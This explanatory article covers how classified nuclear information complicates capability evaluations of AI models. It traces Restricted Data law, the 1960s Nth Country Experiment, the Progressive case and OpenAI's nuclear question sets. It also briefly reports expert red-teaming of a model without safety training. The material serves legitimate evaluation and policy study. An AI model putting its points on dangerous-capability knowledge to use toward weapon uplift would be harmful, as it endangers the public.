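# Classified intelligence and secret knowledge in the testing of AI models

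## Secret information and what a test of an AI model needs

Developers and government agencies test new AI models for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do rather than what it is willing to do. Testers give the model questions or tasks, and someone grades its responses.

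Grading a model's answers requires someone who knows the right ones. In nuclear weapon design, most of the people who know them hold or once held a government clearance, and the law forbids them to pass them on. An AI company's own staff may be unable to tell a sound answer from a fluent wrong one, and the government's weapon scientists, who can, are not allowed to say whether an answer is right.

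The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, leads the government's testing of the most advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's web page *AI*. The other large case is hacking ability, for which President Donald Trump ordered a classified benchmark, or secret standard test, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in June 2026.

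### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has six parts, and secrecy can reach each of them.

| Part | What it is | Why it may be secret |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who might misuse the model, to do what, and which steps they cannot yet manage | It may rest on spying |
| Questions or tasks | What the testers give the model: a written question, or a practice network to break into | The choice of questions can show what a government knows or worries about |
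| Answer key | The right answers, or a rule for recognising success | The answers may be classified facts |
| Grader | The person or program that compares the model's output with the key | The grader has to read the key, and each mark reveals a little of it |
| Threshold | The score at which someone acts, for instance by delaying a release | It shows an adversary what level of ability worries the government |
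| Published result | What outsiders learn: a score, a pass or fail, or only that a test took place | A reader may be able to work back from it to the other parts |

The threat model comes first because it determines what counts as dangerous. Testers usually care about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they already have. A model that recites a physics textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Testers therefore need to know what the person already has. For a foreign weapons programme or a criminal group, only an intelligence agency may be able to tell them.

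Secrecy in one part of a test tends to spread to other parts. If the questions come from public books and only the answer key is secret, the grader still needs a clearance, because marking means reading the key. The marks on single answers also become secret, since anyone who sees an answer with a tick beside it learns the fact. A total over many questions may be safe to publish, depending on how many questions there are and how many times the company may retake the test.

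A secret threshold causes a separate difficulty because a company can learn that its model has crossed the threshold without learning where it is set or what would have kept the model below it. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models cross the threshold, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

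### Clearances and need to know

*Classified National Security Information*, an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, covers most US secrets. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects. Three of these matter for AI testing: intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.

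Information is classified as Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

A person may see classified information only if three conditions are met. An agency head or delegate must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that he or she requires this specific information for a lawful government task. Outsiders most often overlook this last condition. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle a scientist to see a secret AI test to check whether it is any good.

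Agencies must also keep unauthorized people out of any computer system that stores or processes classified information. A tester cannot paste a secret question into a commercial chatbot, because that would put the question on the company's ordinary servers. Testers must either use only questions that are safe to make public or run the model on a system the government has approved for secrets.

The order also lets officials classify a set of individually harmless items if the set reveals a connection that no single item does and that connection meets the standard for secrecy. A list of two hundred test questions, each taken from a library book, could qualify if the selection pointed to the steps that matter most.

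### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapon information falls under its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and its own category, Restricted Data. The Energy Department's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to generate energy. The category excludes data that the government has declassified or formally removed from it.

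Restricted Data has the same three level names, so a document can be Secret under the executive order or Secret Restricted Data under the Act. But the two systems differ in other ways, some of which are directly relevant to AI.

Under the executive order, information is open until an official classifies it, but the Department of Energy presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until its director of classification has ruled. The order covers only information that the government owns, produced or controls, whereas the department can declare privately generated information to be Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that declaration, which must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. In 1979 a court considered how far such a claim can bind people who never held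 a clearance. AI models raise the question again, because a private company's software can in principle write a passage that fits the definition without any official being involved.

An official who classifies information under the executive order normally sets a date for declassifying it, ten years ahead by default and up to twenty-five, with exceptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Documents that contain Restricted Data, however, are never declassified automatically.

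The department presumes that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are unclassified, along with most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons. It presumes that detailed designs and the details of critical steps in making the material are classified. Much of what a model might say about nuclear matters is therefore open to discussion, and the difficulty for a tester is in judging answers near the boundary. The regulation also has its own version of the rule on collections, under which even two unclassified facts can make a classified statement "when combined in a specific way". Language models readily combine scattered facts, so an answer could in principle be classified even if every sentence in the model's training text was unclassified.

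Access to Restricted Data requires a separate clearance, which the Department of Energy calls an access authorization. Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) bars access until investigators have reported on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the government has found that access will not endanger the common defense and security. The department grants two kinds of authorization, L and Q. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that an L requires the kind of investigation other agencies make for a Secret clearance, and a Q the kind they make for Top Secret. Because the department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other classified information at the same level, an L covers only Confidential Restricted Data, and Secret Restricted Data requires a Q.

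An engineer at an AI company who holds a Secret clearance from the Defense Department could read many military secrets and still have no access to the answer key for a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge. Someone with a recent Top Secret clearance can get a Q clearance without a new investigation, but the Energy Department has to grant it, and the person must also need to know the information. Foreign testers face a further barrier because the Atomic Energy Act lets the government share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

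### Neither confirm nor deny

Classified information can become public when a newspaper prints a leak, or when a technical paper by someone outside government contains a fact that the department considers classified. The information stays protected until it is declassified, even though anyone can read it. If the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, a senior official will consider whether to declassify the information.

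Section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs what cleared people do when they come across such material. A person with access to Restricted Data "must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of that material. The department's reason is that a comment can add to the damage by confirming the secret's location, classification or accuracy. A reader without a clearance sees many claims on the web, some true and some nonsense, and could use a weapon scientist's comment to tell which are true.

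The Department of Energy's bulletin *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (September 2014) explains what the rule means in practice. It defines a comment as any activity, spoken or not, that would let an unauthorized person locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. A cleared employee may own a public book that contains secrets, lend it and list it in a bibliography, but may not write in the margin that a passage is correct. The employee may collect articles on nuclear weapons, but may not collect only those that contain classified information, since the selection would reveal that they do. Employees also may not reveal that the department is reviewing a document for secrets. Anyone who intentionally verifies a secret to an unauthorized person risks administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

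Training slides that the Department of Energy (2014) issued the following month give more detail on what counts as confirming accuracy, which includes saying that something "will or will not work". One remark they forbid is a sneering hope that terrorists have read a certain article, because the design in it was a joke. Telling someone that an answer is wrong also breaks the rule, because it saves them from pursuing something that won't work.

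Refusing to answer a question can also give a secret away. In the slides' example, an official is asked in turn whether there are nuclear weapons in three countries and replies "no", "no" and "no comment", so the audience learns that there are weapons in the third. The department advises using one stock reply for every question on a sensitive subject, including those with a harmless answer.

A grader's ordinary work seems to break these rules in several ways. Marking answers right or wrong is commenting on their technical accuracy. Marking the harmless answers and leaving the sensitive ones blank repeats the mistake about the three countries. Collecting the model's most dangerous answers so that the company can train the model not to repeat them resembles making the forbidden collection of articles.

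The rule's wording concerns open literature, not answers that a model gives a tester in private, but this distinction helps the grader very little. Models learn from enormous quantities of public text, so an answer may well restate something already on a web page, and marking the answer then amounts to commenting on that page. If the model worked the fact out unaided, a cleared grader who tells an uncleared engineer that the answer is correct has disclosed a secret directly.

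The department can still choose to publish. The director of classification or an official with delegated authority must first review any material that may contain Restricted Data. Under the regulation, it is also preferable to move the secret portion into a classified addendum if that would let the public see more of the rest. Anything the public learns about a nuclear-related test of an AI model should have passed that review, which may explain why the results are given in only a sentence when a reader would expect a table of scores.

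### Secret answers and secret intelligence

Besides secret answers, testers also use secret threat intelligence, which is information on who wants to cause harm, what they can already do and what holds them back. It goes into the threat model, which guides the choice of questions and the threshold.

The two uses of secret information solve different problems, though they are easy to confuse because both involve cleared people working in closed rooms. Without the secret answer key, testers cannot reliably tell whether the model is right. They can use a proxy test, built from harmless or public material that stands in for the dangerous ability, but judging how good the stand-in is takes someone who knows the secret. Without threat intelligence, testers can grade every answer correctly and still learn little, because they have asked about steps that no adversary finds hard. A first-year chemistry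 question with a publicly available answer may be the most important one in a test if analysts know from secret intelligence that a particular group keeps failing at that step.

The legal basis for secrecy also differs. A nuclear answer key is Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, while intelligence on a terrorist group's difficulties generally falls under the executive order, which keeps it secret largely to protect the source. An agency can sometimes share the conclusion it draws from such intelligence ("test this step harder") without revealing how it knows. It can't do this with an answer key, because the conclusion is itself the secret.

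Grading a hacking test often requires no secret information, because a program can check whether the model got into the practice network. Secrets are more likely to be involved in the tasks, if these use software flaws that the government knows about and the public doesn't, and in judging how much skill is too much.

### One question in two tests

In an invented example, a boat varnish has to cure at a certain temperature or it peels in seawater. An open test asks for that temperature in Celsius, and the answer key says 140 degrees, the number the maker prints on the tin. The model answers 130. A simple program compares the two numbers and marks the answer wrong, and the model scores seven out of ten overall. The testers publish the questions, the key, the model's answers and the score. A month later, a reader points out that the temperature on the tin is in Fahrenheit. The testers correct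 the key and mark the answers again.

Now suppose the varnish belongs to a navy, which keeps the curing temperature secret. Hobbyists on a public forum have guessed 120, 130, 140 and 150 degrees. The model again answers 130, and a grader with security clearance checks the answer key.

If the grader tells the company "correct", the company learns the secret, which one of the hobbyists had guessed. If the grader says "wrong", three guesses remain, and two more wrong marks would leave only one. In information theory, four equally likely guesses amount to two bits of uncertainty (a bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely), and a single mark removes about 0.8 of a bit on average. If the grader marks the other nine questions but declines to mark this one, the company learns which of its ten questions involves a secret.

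So the grader reports only the total, seven out of ten. That is safer, but the total can still reveal answers. A total of ten or zero reveals the mark for every answer. With any other total, the company could change only its varnish answer, from 130 to 140, and resubmit the paper. If the score rose to eight, the company would know that 140 was the right temperature. The navy might therefore accept each paper only once, or report only whether the model reached the threshold. The company then learns whether its model passed, but not which answers to worry about. If the navy's key also confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, no outside reader will point it out.

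The navy may also hold intelligence about the smugglers. Suppose an informer reports that they learned the temperature long ago, but their varnish still fails because they cannot get it to dry evenly. The question about temperature is then nearly useless as a test of uplift, however well the navy guards the answer. The useful question is how to dry varnish evenly, which any paint manual explains and any painter could mark. But if the navy published a test mostly about drying, the smugglers might suspect that there was an informer among them.

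## 1945 to 1995: what outsiders could learn about bomb design

How much an AI model could add to an outsider's knowledge of bomb design depends on how much outsiders could work out before such models existed. The US government tested this in an experiment in the 1960s and argued over it in court in 1979. An unusual law was central to both episodes. Under this law, an idea about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone has it.

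### Ideas that are born secret

Physicists started the secrecy about fission themselves. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and by February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues to hold back their results. Those first attempts failed, but in June 1940 a committee of scientists took over the review of fission papers before publication, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US system. One paper scientists withheld reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. Quist thinks the German project might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

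But outsiders could also learn from what was missing from the journals. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through American and British journals, found nothing on fission and noticed that the leading researchers no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study by the House Committee on Government Operations of how far the government may make private people's work secret, retells this story.

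After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found that line hard to draw, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had targeted atomic projects in the United States and Canada. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which classed nearly all information on atomic energy as Restricted Data. The Act of 1954 opened much reactor technology to industry and made declassification easier, but it kept the Restricted Data category and added the word "design" to its definition.

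Officials call such information "born classified", or born secret, because its subject alone makes it classified. Quist points out that a private person could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it, for lack of a clearance. In practice, however, the law forbids people to communicate the data but not to think of it, and Department of Energy officials told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute prohibited mere possession. The department also could not require private researchers who had never seen Restricted Data to submit their work for review.

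For decades the government mostly relied on asking publishers and companies to help keep nuclear information secret. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium at the commission's request. According to Quist, the department first formally classified privately generated information under its 1998 regulation in June 2001. The information concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

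### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs US nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to play the weapon designers of a country trying to get the bomb. Analysts at the time spoke of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further countries would get it. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the operating rules, which gave the aim as finding out whether "a few well trained people without contact with classified information" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort. The explosion had to be large enough to matter militarily.

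David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had earned doctorates in physics in 1964, in fields far from weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the behaviour of iron under very high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never regularly attended a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen an exhibit that used mousetraps and ping-pong balls to imitate a chain reaction. Selden had taken one semester of nuclear physics and, as far as he could remember, had not heard of one of the two basic types of bomb described in the open literature.

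Participants in the Nth Country Experiment could use any unclassified source they could find. Because anything they designed would automatically be classified, the laboratory first had to get them Q clearances, then keep all weapon secrets from them. They worked at the laboratory but could discuss the substance of the project with the overseeing committee only in writing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the committee wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

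A real country would have run experiments and large calculations, so Livermore's senior staff played the part of that country's support groups. The physicists specified in writing each experiment or calculation they wanted and its conditions. The staff wrote back with the result, using only techniques in the open literature. They didn't share the computer codes they used for calculations, and they never volunteered information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the traveller is facing the wrong way. At the end, in April 1967, the laboratory told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested, and described what their instruments would have recorded.

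The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year. It took about two and a half, mostly part-time, and came to three person-years, almost half of which went into writing up the results. The group had a complete early design by the end of 1965. They then asked for further calculations, expecting to finish in a month or two, but spent another year reaching what they called a completely new level of understanding. They later wrote that they would have submitted something like the early design if they had known how long the rest would take. They had also picked the harder of the two basic bomb types, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished the other much sooner.

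Frank told his audiences that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret, and much of it still is. Government reviewers have blacked out most of the critique of the design by two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, along with Frank's own summary of the conclusions. In the readable passages, Eby and Germain report that the laboratory's better codes gave results that differed from some of the designers' numbers, and they judge at one point that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They also remark that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

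The favourable verdict comes mainly from later accounts. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified papers with commentary from a private research institute unconnected to the NSA, says that Dobson learned whether the bomb would have worked only after the last briefing at Livermore. Frank told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice of December 1967 called the design workable.

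This was close to what AI testers now call an uplift study, in which people attempt a dangerous task with a given set of tools and experts judge how far they get. The tools here were a good library, a large computer and a staff that answered questions. But Livermore had no comparison group attempting the same task with fewer or more sources, so the result shows how far three people got, not how much any one tool helped them. It is more useful to AI testers as a baseline for what able people could do with the tools they already had.

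The baseline applies to a narrow set of people. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and did not think just any three physicists would have succeeded. The rules also removed the hardest parts of a real programme. The designers could assume that any material could be made into any shape, and they did not have to produce the plutonium, which the laboratory considered the major expense. It estimated that the necessary plant would cost $60 million and need a staff of several hundred. Nobody built anything, so manufacturing errors could not affect the result.

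Some conditions made the task harder than it would have been in a real country. The designers never had to defend their ideas aloud to colleagues with different training, and Frank regretted the lack of that criticism. Their questions went to senior weapon scientists, and in the first period they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they delayed some requests and dropped others. In a real programme they could also have changed the design while others were building it.

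The weapons laboratory had trouble keeping secrets from the three designers working inside it, who wrote down every hint they noticed. One autumn a colleague announced a seminar on a particular isotope, and a secretary then rushed around the building collecting the notices because they had not been declassified. The designers concluded at once that the isotope mattered to the laboratory. They noted that the same chance remarks would have meant nothing from people they knew to be ignorant of weapons. The Energy Department's rule against comments by cleared employees rests on the same reasoning.

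### The Progressive case

Twelve years after the imaginary test, the freelance journalist Howard Morland did something similar on his own, putting together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The government did not argue that he had seen or stolen any classified document. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", was meant to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

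In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They answered that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and on March 8 the government sued to stop publication. American courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional.

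Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction anyway on March 26. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) that, to his knowledge, no court had restrained a publication this way before. The defendants said that a diligent reader could find all of Morland's facts in public sources. The government replied that much of the material had never been published, and that even public facts could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and make the right guesses.

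Warren did not believe that the article would let anyone make a weapon unaided. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many able scientists. He worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had left an elementary idea out of an equation for a chain reaction, and that nobody noticed for about a year. He decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war, which no later court could put right.

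Before ruling, the judge offered the parties mediation by a panel that would include two senior weapon scientists and two people from the media, all with clearances. Both sides had to accept within hours, and he issued the injunction the same day.

The defendants soon returned with new evidence that two secret reports, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential concepts. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979), Warren held that this mistake did not put the reports into the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them. He was also not persuaded by newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same ideas. He found that they mentioned many concepts that might or might not matter, while Morland stated precisely which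 ones did.

The injunction lasted until September 1979. That month the *Press Connection*, another Madison newspaper, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur student of weapons, with a diagram of a hydrogen bomb and a list of its parts. The government then dropped the case as pointless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1 without an opinion on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A settlement in September 1980 opened about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone.

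The higher courts therefore never ruled on whether the government can suppress a private person's synthesis of public facts, or reviewed Warren's finding that "communicating" Restricted Data includes printing it in a magazine. Warren did not address the born-secret doctrine by name, though the House Committee on Government Operations thought he had arguably accepted it. Before the ruling, the press lawyer James Goodale had objected in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the theory required no proof of a leak, or even that anyone had classified the information. An Energy Department official told Congress that the law had worked because the government had won its injunction. Representative Paul McCloskey called the law "illusory", replying that the secret had come out anyway.

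The government's lawsuit also publicly confirmed that Morland was largely right. To win the injunction, the government had to show that his article was accurate, so Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore in a public affidavit that its description of the basic principles was generally correct. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this disclosure in a letter to Senator John Glenn. Officials classified the letter too, and declassified it only on the day before a congressional hearing eleven months later.

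### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Warren thought that once a country had grasped the basic concepts, "the remainder of the process may easily follow." In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued nearly the opposite. They held that weapon design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that resides in them rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their fuller definition, which covers knowledge that has not been put into explicit form "(and perhaps cannot be)".

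They drew their evidence from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. The clearest case is Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first bombs. As they recounted in The Independent, its physicists at first thought that producing plutonium and enriched uranium would be difficult and that the bomb itself would be easy. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join because the job would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The designers' recollections also support the argument. The National Security Archive cites the work for describing design as a matter of shared judgement, in which senior colleagues review what individuals propose.

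MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be "uninvented", even if every document remained in the archive. Anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them. Later writers have built on this idea. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), for example, includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

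The spread of the bomb is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. Both delays fit the argument, but both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium in those years, so missing skill cannot explain the whole delay in either case.

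The obvious counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment, in which three people who had never worked with a weapon designer produced a design that Livermore considered a success. It weakens the claim that designing a bomb on paper requires an apprenticeship, but it barely affects the claim about building one, because the operating rules excused the physicists from making anything. Frank himself shared some of the Edinburgh view. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder and at least as important.

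Another reply is that countries can develop the skill themselves. Physics Today asks where newer nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapon scientists, a question that would hardly arise if an experienced teacher were indispensable. Spinardi (1998) later conceded in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that the matter is hard to settle, because people can always dispute what the tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and their positions tend to follow their interests. A laboratory that wants to keep its designers employed, for example, has a reason to call their skill irreplaceable.

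A country with all the written knowledge about bomb design would still have most of the work left to do. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with an incomplete list of what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project and somewhere to test the result. Selden, who went on to a career in weapon design, still thought late in life that a terrorist group could succeed if its members were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

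### A tool that supplies text and calculation

A language model gives its user written explanations and, with the right software, calculations. The Nth Country physicists already had similar help from some of the best-informed people in the world, though these experts answered only the exact question they were asked. Dobson and colleagues thought that a major part of the problem was "to come up with the right questions". A model would have removed two of the difficulties they described, because it can suggest the next question and nobody minds looking foolish in front of it. But they succeeded without one, so a model would mainly save time for people with their training. The experiment offers no evidence about how much a model would help a chemist, an engineer or a first-year student, who might gain much more or might be unable to use the answers at all. A modern uplift study would have to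 recruit such people and record how long they took as well as whether they finished.

Warren's two opinions suggest measuring whether a model can tell right ideas from wrong ones. A model that lists a dozen plausible ideas, three of them right, resembles the speculative articles he dismissed, while a model that reliably picks out the three resembles Morland's article. A tester who checks only whether a correct fact appears somewhere in the output would score both models the same, so the tester has to count the wrong answers too.

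If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a model's high score on written questions overstates what its user could build, because the missing skill lies in workshops and in the judgement of experienced colleagues. But their definition of tacit knowledge includes both what may be impossible to write down and what nobody has bothered to write down, and a patient tutor could supply part of the latter. Calculation also has limits. The Nth Country designers had the use of a large computer, but Eby and Germain, who had better codes and long experience, thought the designers trusted their predicted yield too much. People still dispute whether any of this makes a model's knowledge of bomb design worth testing, but a written test alone could not show whether the user would know when to distrust the model's answer.

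## From 2023: testing nuclear knowledge without secret material

AI companies began testing their models' nuclear knowledge with material their own staff could lawfully read. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring dangerous abilities before it releases a model. One of the four risk categories it promised to track was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) OpenAI had to write a test for the nuclear part without access to Restricted Data.

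### OpenAI's question sets

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the safety report published with the model in January 2025, gives the fullest account of the method. OpenAI used two sets of questions and a round of red-teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand for dangerous behaviour or knowledge.

| Test | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons | Best score 77% |
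| Radiological and nuclear expert knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge and for calculation | Best score 74% |
| Expert probing | 123 conversations between 10 specialists and an o3-mini without safety training | 61 rated low risk, 54 medium, 8 high (all 8 later lowered) |

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both question sets. The larger set covers topics from reactor physics and radiation detection to weapons physics. The smaller set is closer to what a criminal might want to know, with questions on sabotage and the theft of radioactive sources. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* of February 2025 gives the best score on each set, both achieved by deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports.

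These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the sets are small. If the 87 questions are treated as a random sample of those Hecla might have asked, the 74% score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The margin on the larger set is between five and six points. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, also from February 2025, deep research beat the earlier model o1 by three points on the larger set, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All the models except the older GPT-4o scored about the same. OpenAI recruited experts to take several of its biology tests, but the GPT-4.5 card gives no human score for either of these sets, so a reader can't tell whether 74% is what a good student or a weapon designer would score.

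For the expert probing, the data company Scale recruited the ten specialists, who took a short quiz on OpenAI's risk levels and then talked with a version of o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse. They rated eight of the conversations high. Later reviewers lowered all eight ratings, and the released version of the model mostly refused the same prompts. OpenAI had no classified information to consult, so nobody settled the disagreement by looking up the right answer.

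OpenAI stated this limit in all three cards. It wrote that it "did not use or access any U.S. classified information or restricted data" and so could not fully assess certain steps in developing a weapon. A comprehensive test would require the help of the Department of Energy. Anthropic had begun testing its own models with the department's nuclear agency, the NNSA, in 2024. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that it could judge only what it was able to test. It also pointed out that fissile material and enrichment plants are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide, which is true regardless of the model's test scores.

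### From tracked risk to research topic

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not already achievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a list of "research categories", which do not meet all five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. It explained that much of the information needed for a working weapon is secret, so weapon development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also cited the physical barriers.

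OpenAI did not say which condition nuclear risk failed, but this explanation points mainly to measurability. If so, secrecy both weakened the test and became a reason to stop relying on it. The company said it would keep building safeguards against weapon-related requests and would consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk. The change drew little protest. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong that criticizes much else in the new rules, accepts this part ("I can live with that") because its author considers biology by far the largest of the four threats.

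OpenAI named nuclear risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law and had published by May 2026. The document lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers, but the upper two of its three tiers of CBRN ability mention only biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI has set no nuclear threshold for a model to cross. The capability assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. It includes no nuclear test, and the two question sets no longer appear.

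Google has kept nuclear risk in its framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information as one of four risk domains, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still has a section on CBRN misuse. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' tests, uses Google's term "Uplift Level 1" and records tests in all four CBRN subjects. But an outsider cannot tell from a verdict on the combined category how the model did on the nuclear part.

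Elon Musk's company xAI stated in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear abilities, citing the strength of existing controls on the spread of weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers belong to, acknowledges in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers reduce risk more in the nuclear field than in biology or hacking. It still calls assessing the nuclear risk essential, and names the sensitivity of nuclear information as one of the difficulties.

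### A benchmark made from what was safe to publish

By March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues had released a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but the test has no nuclear questions.

The researchers wrote threat models, then drew up questions that an attacker might face along the way, and had at least two experts from different organizations check each question. The work cost more than $200,000. They also wanted the benchmark to measure "unlearning", a kind of training that removes dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest.

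A public list of the most dangerous questions and their answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues removed sensitive material and anything that US export controls cover. They collected questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. In hacking, for instance, the questions cover expert skills such as working out how a program functions from its finished code. They exclude both the definition of ransomware, which is too harmless to be useful, and instructions for attacking a power grid, which are too dangerous to publish.

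The filter makes a low score more informative than a high one. If nobody can carry out the dangerous step without the neighbouring knowledge, a model that lacks that knowledge probably can't help with the step. But a high score doesn't show that a model can help. Li and colleagues warned that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence. It may also lack the facts that the filter removed.

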